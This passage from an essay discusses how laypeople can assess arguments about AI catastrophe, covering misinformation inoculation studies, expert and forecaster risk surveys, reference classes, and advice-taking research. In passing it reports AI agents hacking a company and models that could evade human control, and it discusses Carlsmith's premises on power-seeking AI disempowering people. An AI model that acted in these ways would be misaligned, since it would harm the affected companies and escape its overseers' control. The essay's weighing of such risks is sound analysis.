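*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) applied signal detection theory to five earlier papers on the game Bad News and a similar one about COVID-19. It measured how well people told true news from fake on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. In one controlled experiment, players of Bad News went from 0.73 to 0.75 and the control group from 0.70 to 0.71. But response bias, on a scale from −1 (very trusting) to 1 (very suspicious), rose from 0.07 to 0.24 among players and only from 0.03 to 0.07 in the control group.

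In the 2019 study, discrimination improved from 0.88 to 0.91. But the true headlines were about heavily covered events, so even a much more suspicious player would have had trouble doubting them. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that when the true and false headlines were comparable, the games made people more suspicious without making them more discerning.

Roozenbeek's collaborators replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, including van der Linden, 2025). It combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford writes that this made him more inclined to believe inoculation works, but he points out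 that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If their false headlines shared some unrealistic sign of being false, people could have learned to spot that sign, and the 33 experiments would provide little more evidence than one. He also mentions an independent study, led by Emma Hoes, which found more suspicion and no better discrimination.

Two months after the reply, the critics published a new test in *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025). Earlier research with about 1,000 people in India had found that Bad News improved discrimination by 0.45 standard deviations, the game's best result. But everyone had rated one set of headlines before playing and another set afterwards, so the second set might have been easier. The new test used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants, but swapped the two sets for about half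 of them. Neither discrimination nor suspicion changed significantly. The experiment was very likely to detect an improvement of 0.30 standard deviations, but could have missed one of 0.10.

Other trials also found small effects. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that one inoculation made people slightly better at identifying false statements in favour of delaying climate action, by 0.11 standard deviations, but no better at judging three other types of statement. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether people use what they have learned when nobody tells them to look for a technique, and found only limited benefits.

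The meta-analysis is good evidence that inoculation can help people tell reliable from unreliable headlines and posts of the kinds its developers use. Whether it improves their judgment elsewhere is much less clear. The effects also fade. In one experiment on the game Bad News that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe, they were negligible nine weeks after people played. In another, they lasted 13 weeks, probably because the researchers kept testing people.

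### Practice with answers

Feedback may help more than warnings. Seabrooke and colleagues list an experiment with 2,558 people in which some only played the game Bad News and others also did exercises that gave them feedback. With feedback, discrimination improved very slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations, and suspicion rose by 0.16. With the game alone, discrimination did not improve and suspicion rose by 0.35.

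Courses in critical thinking offer much more practice than a 15-minute game. A 2015 meta-analysis by Philip Abrami and colleagues covered 341 results and found that teaching critical thinking raised scores on standardised tests of it by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. At that size of effect, the average student who received the teaching would score higher than about 62% of those who did not. But students taking these tests are told to look for flaws. The Nijmegen students who read about an oral exam were not, and they hardly ever mentioned the flaws in the text. To protect people from bad arguments, a course would have to change how they read when nobody has told them to look for flaws.

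Practice is also harder to arrange for AI catastrophe arguments, because nobody has confirmed answers to check against. A teacher could use old scientific disputes or short-term forecasts about AI, but skill at those might not carry over to catastrophe arguments. Researchers could test whether it does by training half the participants in an experiment that compares sound and flawed arguments about AI.

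### Inoculating people about AI

Training people to recognize misleading argument techniques could help them with arguments on both sides. The claim that we must choose between worrying about extinction and dealing with AI's present harms is a false dilemma. So is the claim that we must either stop all AI research or die, unless someone has ruled out the options in between. A trained reader might also notice when a writer dismisses pessimists for resembling a cult, or optimists for working at AI companies, without answering their arguments.

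But an argument can use a manipulative technique and still have a true conclusion. Roozenbeek and colleagues say that their manipulative posts were not always false, and that people can use emotional language without being manipulative. A title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would alarm people whether or not the book's argument was sound. Sometimes there are only two options, and an author's financial interests can be a legitimate reason to trust them less.

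The training might also teach laypeople to reject the worst arguments on each side without making them better at choosing between the best ones. Carlsmith, for example, writes calmly, attacks nobody and lists his own doubts. None of the five videos would help a reader decide whether to assign his third premise a probability of 40% or 10%.

Inoculating people against a particular claim requires someone who already knows that the claim is false. Scientific consensus can provide that knowledge for vaccines and climate change, but on AI catastrophe each side would have to rely on its own view. Following McGuire's method, a safety campaign could warn people to expect the argument that engineers can just switch off a dangerous AI, then present a weak version of it and refute that. An AI company could use the same method against the claim that advanced systems will seek power, dismissing it as science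 fiction. If both succeeded, each audience would keep the view it started with, and the side with the sound argument would find it harder to persuade people who were wrong.

McGuire, though, chose beliefs that almost everyone held firmly, and Fransen and colleagues dropped students who were not already fairly sure of the beliefs. Many laypeople have no firm belief about AI catastrophe, so an early warning about one side's arguments might help create a belief instead of protecting one. That would make it more important for people to hear both sides at about the same time, although AI Impacts' poll with counterarguments didn't show that this improves their judgement.

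### Suspicion on purpose

Epistemic learned helplessness resembles the suspicion that critics say the games produce, except that people adopt it deliberately. Someone who follows the policy sets such a high threshold for accepting arguments that hardly any argument in the field can persuade them. This doesn't make them better at telling good arguments from bad ones, and Alexander doesn't claim that it does.

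The policy does not harm a person who cannot tell sound arguments from unsound ones at all, but it does harm the people in the example, whose d′ was 0.59 before training. If they raised their threshold until they accepted only about 1% of unsound arguments, they would accept only about 4% of sound ones.

Alexander's policy has two advantages over the suspicion people pick up from a game. People can limit the policy to subjects they know they judge badly, while a player may come to doubt all news, including news they could judge well. People can also follow the policy without calling an argument unsound, whereas suspicious players rate headlines as less reliable.

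## What to believe after declining to assess the arguments

Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that when he can't judge an argument, his rule is to ignore it and "stick with my prior". This doesn't settle what the prior should be, and Bayes' rule can't supply one because it only describes how to change an existing belief. Alexander could fall back on the consensus among archaeologists, but a layperson who declines to assess AI catastrophe arguments has no such consensus to use.

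Most people have some belief about AI before they read a careful argument, perhaps from *The Terminator*, a headline or a worried friend. These beliefs can be alarming. The Americans in AI Impacts' largest poll started with an average risk estimate of about 24%, and even the newcomers in Kestin and Soares' Harvard audience started at around 50%.

A prior can also be left over from an earlier argument. Suppose two sisters both think the risk is 5%. One watches Cegłowski's talk and drops to 1%, while the other reads Yudkowsky and Soares and rises to 20%. Both then read Alexander's essay and decide to ignore all further arguments about AI. They will stay at 1% and 20% because of which argument each happened to encounter first. To apply the policy consistently, they would also have to return to 5%, but few people remember their earlier beliefs well enough to do that. It makes more sense to choose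 a fallback belief deliberately.

### Common sense

In 2013, Alexander's rule of rejecting whatever sounds weird would have put the risk of AI catastrophe close to zero for almost everyone.

The idea has become much less weird since then. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the same statement about extinction as Hinton and Bengio. In a poll of 1,001 American voters two months later, 70% agreed with the statement. In March 2026 Bengio told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). That September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety there, then put the chance of extinction within ten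 years at more than 10%, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported.

Within about a week, Politico polled 2,064 American adults. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning the development of superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea.

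So someone following the weirdness rule would have dismissed the argument in 2013 but would have little reason to do so in 2026, although the argument itself has changed much less than its reputation. Some of the change in reputation reflects real evidence, such as the swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked another company in the summer of 2026, but some of it reflects who happened to be in the news. If common sense mostly follows what prominent people say, a layperson can get the same information more accurately from surveys of experts.

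### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. The 1,321 who were asked and answered how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A few very high answers can raise the mean this far above the median. If nine people say 5% and one says 100%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.5%.

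AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. A layperson who defers to AI researchers could therefore use 10% as a fallback, though it is more a midpoint between differing views than a shared view. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%.

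Only about 10% of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply than others. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, and 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, only about 20% of all researchers would. In the newer survey, 51% of respondents put it that high. The same correction reduces this to about 26%, which would put the true median below 10%. There could also be bias in the other direction, because the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less.

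Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how AI Impacts framed its question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that it randomly gave each respondent one of three versions, and that in 2023 the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. This is reassuring about those three versions, but wording had a huge effect elsewhere in the survey. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance that it would be possible to automate every *occupation* only by 2098.

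A layperson who defers to one famous expert still has to choose which expert. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of the chance of AI doom of 10% to 25% from Amodei, 10% to 20% from Hinton and 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, while LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

A layperson might also ask a chatbot. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question about this risk. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers in 2023. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published polls and other human writing, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. It also hides how much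 people disagree. More expensive models gave higher answers, from about 7% for a typical cheap model to 13% for an expensive one.

### What forecasters say

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer forecasts from a panel of AI experts, but for a different outcome, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid.

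Using these figures requires a view about how fast AI will progress. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who thought rapid progress 25% likely would put the overall risk at 4%, and someone who thought it 75% likely would put it at 8%. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI progress, though they may have learned from that. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk may therefore be out of date.

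The 10% estimates are for different outcomes, so they don't show that experts agree. Hubinger meant the extinction of humanity within a decade, AI Impacts' researchers meant extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time, and the Institute's panel meant the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports another 10% estimate, from more than 270 experts, for the chance that AI causes over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years unless people introduce more safeguards. An event could easily meet that last description and still fall far short of an AI catastrophe.

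### Choosing what AI resembles

A layperson who doesn't want to rely on anyone's opinion could look at what happened in similar cases. An insurer, for example, estimates your chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, who are your *reference class*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that using a different set of past accidents might change the insurer's estimate by 20%, and that this is good enough for insurance.

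For AI, the choice of class matters far more. The table uses a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one to the number of catastrophes and two to the number of cases. This keeps a short record from producing 0% or 100%. The counts in the first two rows are invented for illustration.

| Reference class | Cases | Catastrophes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecies that the world will soon end | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
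| Major new technologies | 50 | 0 | 1.9% |
| Close relatives of humans, counting extinctions | 11 | 4 | 38% |
| Close relatives of humans, counting loss of control | 11 | 11 | 92% |

The last two rows are based on four extinct kinds of human, including the Neanderthals, and the seven living species of great ape besides our own. The apes survive, but people decide what happens to their forests. The estimate is 38% if only extinction counts as a catastrophe, and 92% if losing control of your future also counts, as it does under the usual definition of AI catastrophe. The highest estimate in the table is more than 180 times the lowest.

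Each class has an obvious weakness. Briggs's prophecies mostly came from religion, and the people who made them had no working prototype. Our list of technologies can't include one that wiped out humanity, because nobody would have survived to write it. Nobody knows how large a part our ancestors played in the disappearance of the Neanderthals, and apes didn't design humans or test them first. As titotal writes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low figure, but for current AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

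Combining the classes doesn't remove the problem. Using the first and last rows, someone who thinks AI is 90% likely to resemble the failed prophecies and 10% likely to resemble the arrival of a more capable species gets an estimate of 9.7%. If they reduce the 10% to 5%, the estimate falls to 5.1%. Nearly all of the estimate comes from the weight they give the comparison with other species, and to choose that weight they have to go back to assessing Carlsmith's premises.

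### Suspending judgement and still voting

On Huemer's view, a layperson should suspend judgement when experts disagree this much. Suspending judgement does not mean acting as if the risk were zero or giving it even odds, though people often take it to mean one or the other.

A probability of 0% is a firm belief that something won't happen, and by Bayes' rule no evidence could raise it. A probability of 50% is also a definite view, and it depends on how you describe the possibilities. Dividing your belief equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives catastrophe 50%, but dividing it equally among extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither gives the two catastrophes a combined 67%. Someone who suspends judgement could instead keep a range, such as 1% to 10%, without favouring any number within it.

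Laypeople who decline to assess the arguments still have to vote, and staying at home leaves the decision to people who have made up their minds. Some decisions are the same across the whole range of risk estimates. Suppose each voter values avoiding a catastrophe at $5 million, which is within the range governments use when deciding how much to spend to save a life. A safety testing programme would cost each voter $200 and reduce the risk by a hundredth, for example from 1% to 0.99%. A long pause in AI development would cost each voter $100,000 in lost lifetime income and halve the risk. The table shows what each precaution would be worth to a voter.

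| Precaution | Cost | Worth if the risk is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | $200 | $50 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Long pause | $100,000 | $2,500 | $25,000 | $250,000 |

Testing is worthwhile at both 1% and 10%, so a voter can support it without choosing between them. The pause is worthwhile at 10% but not at 1%, so a voter who keeps the whole range can't decide whether to support it. Testing is not worthwhile below 0.4%, and the superforecasters' estimate is just under that, at 0.38%. All the costs and effects here are invented, but they show that a range is enough to decide on some policies and not others. One of Hanania's readers went further and argued that very similar policies are appropriate at 2% and 17%. This is true of cheap precautions, but in this example the pause would be justified only at 17%.

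Voters should also be careful about using an optimistic forecast as a reason to oppose precautions. Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that forecasters may give low estimates because they expect governments to restrict AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If a forecaster gives a 1% estimate on the assumption that voters will support such measures, that estimate is not a reason to vote against them.

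### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for AI. Past cases don't help because AI has no good reference class. Theory can work for asteroids, because physicists understand impacts and can extrapolate from thousands of small ones to the rare large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how societies will develop and control AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

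Trusting people with good forecasting records doesn't solve this, they argue. Such skill may not carry over to AI, and records are a very poor way to expose people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. By the same formula, it would still take about ten thousand to expose someone who never went below 10%.

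Narayanan and Kapoor also think researchers and forecasters have reasons to overestimate the risk. For example, people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and those who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

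One of their readers, Aryeh Englander, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim, that they would increase the danger. He agreed that policies should help even if the risk is low, but asked whether they shouldn't also help if it is high. His objection seems right. The testing programme in the example would not meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, because it isn't worth its cost when the risk is negligible. Rejecting it for that reason treats the risk as negligible in practice, which is also an estimate of the risk.

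Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, because a democratic government owes its citizens reasons they can't reasonably reject. That is a serious argument about what governments may do, but a layperson can't use it to judge how likely a catastrophe is. Someone could accept it in full and still think the risk is 10%.

Another reader raised a problem with calculations like the one about testing. To choose a policy, you need to know how much it would reduce the risk, which depends on what would happen without it. Climate researchers can describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. But AI companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions, so it's unclear what "no precautions" would mean. A voter who is unsure whether testing would reduce the risk by a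 hundredth or not at all has as much reason for doubt as one who is unsure whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

Replacing the numbers with words would not remove the uncertainty, and it could hide how much people disagree. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for estimates about a thousand times lower.

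A layperson who falls back on the superforecasters' 0.38% will hold very different beliefs from one who falls back on the researchers' 10%. The gap is partly because the lower figure covers only extinction, and only until 2100. But an argument would need a likelihood ratio of about 29 to move someone from 0.38% to 10%, and in the most successful of the debate experiments, being persuaded justified a ratio of only about 7. So a person who refuses to let a book change their mind can still shift their beliefs several times as much by choosing a different survey. If they see the numbers before choosing, they can also pick whichever fallback supports what they already wanted to believe.

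## When relying on proxies is more accurate than judging for yourself

Huemer's comparison of two measuring instruments assumes that you can use only one of them. But a layperson who has read a book about AI and also looked up a survey has two readings and could combine them. Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer. Your own judgement is right 60% of the time, and a proxy, such as the majority view among specialists, is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, 100 such questions will on average turn out like this:

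| | Proxy right | Proxy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You are right | 48 | 12 |
| You are wrong | 32 | 8 |

You and the proxy agree on 56 questions, and the shared answer is right on 48 of them, or 86%. You disagree on 44, and the proxy is right on 32 of those, or 73%. So you get the most answers right by always going with the proxy, and your own judgement only affects how confident you should be in its answer.

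Adding your own judgement to the proxy improves your probabilities only slightly, even if you give it exactly the right weight. The average squared gap between your probabilities and the truth falls from 0.160 to 0.156. Giving your judgement too much weight does far more harm. Suppose you answer 100 questions and side with yourself in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random. You will overrule the proxy on 11 questions and get 3 of them right, while the proxy would have got 8, so your accuracy falls from 80% to 75%.

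Your own view can matter more when the starting odds are uneven. If a claim has a one in six chance of being true, a proxy in its favour raises that to 44%, and your own agreement raises it to 55%, which changes the verdict from probably false to probably true. Small changes in confidence can also matter when a decision depends on the exact probability, as when a voter decides whether a precaution against AI is worth taking.

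If you are right 60% of the time on average, your accuracy may still vary a lot between subjects. Suppose a fifth of the questions fall within your field, and you are right on 90% of those and 52.5% of the rest. If you trust yourself on that fifth and the proxy on everything else, you will be right 82% of the time, which is better than the proxy alone, but you can only do this if you know which questions fall within your field.

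### Split experts and shared mistakes

If experts are so evenly split that the proxy is right only 52% of the time, while you are still right 60% of the time, you will be right 58% of the time when you disagree with it, so your own judgement is the better guide. But it is doubtful that a layperson would still be right 60% of the time on questions that divide the experts. The lay judges in the debates staged by Carro and colleagues were right 57.6% of the time, which could have been luck. If you are also right only 52% of the time, the answer is only 54% likely to be right even when you and the proxy agree.

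A narrow majority of experts can be more informative than it looks. If 100 experts judged a question independently and each had a 60% chance of being right, a 55-to-45 majority would be right 98% of the time. Real experts' judgments aren't fully independent, because they read the same papers and talk to each other. Worsnip cites Alvin Goldman's point that someone who merely repeats another person's opinion adds no evidence, and Jennifer Lackey's reply that experts usually do some checking before repeating an opinion. If the 100 experts provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, the same majority amounts to a lead of one vote and would be right about 60% of the time.

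Your mistakes may also overlap with the experts', especially if the same arguments convinced you both. The table holds your accuracy at 60% and the proxy's at 80%, and varies how many of the proxy's 20 mistakes you share.

| Mistakes you share | Chance the proxy is right if you agree | Chance the proxy is right if you disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 (independent) | 86% | 73% |
| 14 of 20 | 79% | 81% |
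| 20 of 20 | 75% | 100% |

In the middle row, your judgement adds almost nothing. In the last row, agreeing with the proxy should make you slightly *less* confident in it, because you share all its mistakes and disagree with it only when it is right. So a layperson who finds Carlsmith's report convincing, and then learns that a specialist did too, shouldn't treat the two judgements as independent.

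### What favours each policy

Several conditions change how accurate you or the proxy will be:

| Condition | Effect | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts find out whether their past answers were right | Proxy more accurate | Proxy |
| Experts who have studied the question agree | Proxy more accurate | Proxy |
| The premise is technical | You are less accurate | Proxy |
| Skilled advocates chose the arguments you read | You are less accurate | Proxy |
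| Experts are split or biased | Proxy less accurate | Direct assessment |
| General knowledge is enough to judge the premise | You are more accurate | Direct assessment |
| You have time to check sources | You are more accurate, and share fewer mistakes | Direct assessment |

Experts disagree about AI risk, which makes their opinion a less reliable guide, but skilled advocates write the books on it, which makes the arguments harder for a layperson to judge. Expert disagreement doesn't make laypeople any better at this. When expert opinion and personal judgment are both unreliable, the most accurate policy is to keep a wide range of probabilities.

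A biased proxy can still be useful if you know the direction of its bias. Suppose people who build AI would call a safe system safe 95% of the time and a dangerous one safe 80% of the time. Their reassurance would then be very weak evidence, but they would be four times as likely to warn about a dangerous system as about a safe one (20% against 5%). By the same reasoning, reassurance from researchers who entered the field because they were worried deserves extra weight. In practice, the direction of the bias is harder to know, since a company might also benefit from describing its product as dangerously powerful.

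The conditions point to different policies for different steps of Carlsmith's argument.

| Premise | What matters | Best guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Highly capable planning systems become possible | Technical, with some feedback from short-term forecasts | Proxy |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | Partly technical, partly about business | Proxy for the technical part, own judgement for the rest |
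| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | Technical core on which specialists disagree, plus how companies behave | Range of specialist views for the core, own judgement on companies |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | Mostly institutions and politics, with no direct feedback | Own judgement, with a wide range |
| 5. It disempowers nearly everyone | The same, but further from anyone's experience | An even wider range |
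| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | Mostly moral | Own judgement |

The case for relying on a proxy is strongest for premise 1, because checking past forecasts against outcomes can help a layperson choose between proxies. On the Forecasting Research Institute's four questions about AI progress, experts gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than superforecasters did. That is a small sample, but there are even fewer comparable results for premise 5.

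The case for direct assessment is strongest for premise 6, where AI researchers have no special authority. Worsnip uses the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's phrase "epistemic trespassing" for experts who claim authority outside their field, such as a climate scientist claiming special authority on what we owe future generations. On premises 4 and 5, neither researchers nor diplomats have a record of being right about anything like an AI takeover.

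### How people use advice

All this assumes that people give each source the right weight, but experiments suggest they usually give their own opinion too much. In a typical experiment, you estimate something, such as the distance between two cities, then see an adviser's estimate and revise your own. The weight of advice is the share of the gap that you close:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

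On average, people move 39% of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, a weight of 0.39. If you say 300 km and the adviser says 400 km, that means settling on 339 km. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) takes this average from *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* by Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), which covers 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low-quality advice, 37% towards those described neutrally and 48% towards those who sounded like good sources. Bailey and colleagues say that moving about halfway is rational when the estimates are independent and the advice is well-intentioned.

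Moving halfway toward an adviser's estimate is too little if the adviser is much better than you. Suppose your estimates are typically off by 100 km and an expert's by 50 km, and your errors are independent and don't lean in either direction. You would do best to move 80% of the way to the expert's estimate, which leaves a typical error of 45 km. Copying the expert leaves 50 km, and moving 48% of the way leaves 57 km. So combining the estimates the way people usually do is less accurate than deferring, even though combining them perfectly would be more accurate. This strongly supports Huemer's warning against combining the two.

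People may give their own opinion too much weight partly because they know the reasons for it but not the reasons for the adviser's. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 89 people, who watched a cloud of dots for half a second and judged which way some of them were moving together. Participants then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer. They relied more on better advisers, and the advice generally helped, but they still gave their own judgement too much weight, and they lost the most potential accuracy with the better advisers. They did this even when the researchers told them how accurate they and the adviser were, which suggests that not knowing the adviser's reasons isn't the full explanation.

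The task was about eyesight, and people may treat advice about AI differently. But the result suggests that knowing that specialists are more reliable isn't enough. A layperson could choose how much weight to give a survey before looking up its results, and then stick to that choice.

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that distrusting advice may be sensible outside the laboratory, where trusting people too readily can have very bad results. Many people who give opinions about AI have something to gain from persuading others, unlike the adviser in an experiment about dots. This is a good reason to choose experts carefully, but a weaker reason to trust your own view, because the arguments behind it probably also came from people with something to gain.

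### Looking things up

A layperson who doesn't want to rely on anyone might search online. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested how well this works in five experiments with Americans. In the first, participants judged popular news articles less than 48 hours old. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the truth. Encouraging participants to search online made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe a false or misleading article.

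In the second experiment, people judged whether an article was true, searched for information about it, and then judged it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a false article false switched to calling it true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to calling it false. Results were similar in the third experiment, which took place months after the articles were published, when fact-checkers had more time to respond.

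Searching also increased belief in true articles, so these results don't simply show that searching misleads people. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often people judged an article to be true.

| Experiment | True articles | False or misleading articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some people searched, others didn't | +7.2 | +5.7 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +2.1 | +7.1 |
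| 3. The same, months later | +4.7 | +6.6 |
| 4. The same, COVID-19 articles only | +3.0 | +6.7 |
| 5. Some people searched, others didn't | +15.0 | +10.7 |

In the first and last experiments, searching raised belief in true articles slightly more than in false ones. In the others, it raised belief in false articles more. The increases for true articles in experiments 2 and 4 could be due to chance. Overall, searching seems to have made people more trusting without making them clearly better at telling true from false. However, belief in true articles had less room to rise, because most people already believed the ones from mainstream sources.

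The words people searched for made a big difference to the results they saw. In the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded people's Google searches. Of the searches that used a false article's headline or web address, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that used that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those with "famine" alone did. People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe false articles than people who didn't search. But the experiment didn't assign search results at random, so these people may already have been better judges.

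Searching doesn't always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching, although they had mostly doubted them already. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) found that attempts to improve people's searches had limited success, but people who read the search listings in full seemed to write better queries, probably because they picked up words that weren't in the article. Talking to a chatbot may also help people judge a particular claim, but *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports no lasting improvement in their ability to tell true from false.

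Aslett and colleagues ran their experiments between 2019 and 2021, and search engines may have changed since then. They also studied news stories, not arguments. But the choice of search terms could cause a similar problem with AI. Searching for "instrumental convergence" will mostly turn up people who take the idea seriously, and searching for "AI doom cult" will mostly turn up people who don't. Describing the disputed claim in ordinary words and searching for evidence on both sides would be better.

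### Checking a little to decide whom to trust

You can also use your own judgement to choose the proxy. In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes how he occasionally stops trusting other people on a narrow question and studies it himself until he can keep up with the experts. He estimates that 99% of his beliefs still depend on trust.

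Karnofsky's main example is the claim that giving people insecticide-treated bednets is a cheap way to prevent malaria. The usual argument is that rigorous trials showed that nets save lives. Karnofsky read the main review and many of the trials, and learned that researchers in some of them had visited homes daily or weekly to make sure people used the nets, which charities don't do. The last trial had also ended in 2001, so mosquitoes might since have become resistant to the insecticide. He and his colleagues looked for data on current net use and concluded that it was probably similar to use in the trials. When someone told them that malaria fell wherever charities handed out nets, they found that some of the supposed data were estimates that *assumed* nets reduce malaria.

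The usual case mostly held up, though Karnofsky still had doubts about resistance. He says most such investigations leave him with much more doubt. They also take so much time that nobody could investigate all six of Carlsmith's premises this way. Instead, Karnofsky often studies a small part of a subject, looks for people who reason well about that part, and trusts them on the rest. He cares more about whether they are thoughtful and responsive than whether they agree with him, because he may have misunderstood the part he studied.

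An easier version is to check whether people describe their sources fairly. Karnofsky sometimes looks up what a person said when someone else criticises them for it, and he has been surprised by how often the critic misrepresented it. A layperson can do this without knowing who is right about AI.

Checking a few of a writer's references can be quite informative. Suppose careful writers describe 95% of their sources fairly, careless ones describe 70% fairly, and you think a writer is equally likely to be either kind. You check five references at random and all five hold up. That result is 4.6 times as likely with a careful writer, so the chance that the writer is careful rises from 50% to 82%. If exactly one of the five had failed, it would have fallen from 50% to 36%. These are much larger changes than most laypeople could justify from finding the writer's argument convincing.

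But a careful writer can still be wrong, and care in one field may not carry over to another. The professor who admired Velikovsky's astronomy could have confirmed that Velikovsky quoted astronomers accurately and still missed that comets can't do what he claimed. Karnofsky's recommendation also comes from his own experience, and he gives no scores to show that people who follow it choose better experts.

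### Marking the steps you take on trust

You can also write the argument out and mark every step you haven't checked. Mathematicians do something similar with proof assistants, programs that check proofs. In a proof assistant called Lean, you can type "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the program accepts that step for now and checks the rest of the argument.

Writing an argument out can reveal steps you hadn't noticed. Someone might say that AI safety research is useful because superintelligence would be enormously important and nobody knows how to give it good goals. They would also be taking for granted that researchers can do useful work before they know what the technology will look like, that no other upheaval will come first, and that people won't learn what they need from weaker systems along the way.

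Here is how a layperson might do this for Carlsmith's premise 3, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy. The probabilities are invented, and each applies only if the steps above it are true.

| Step | Basis | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers select systems by their behaviour and can't directly set their objectives | Trust: specialists on both sides told the reader so | 95% |
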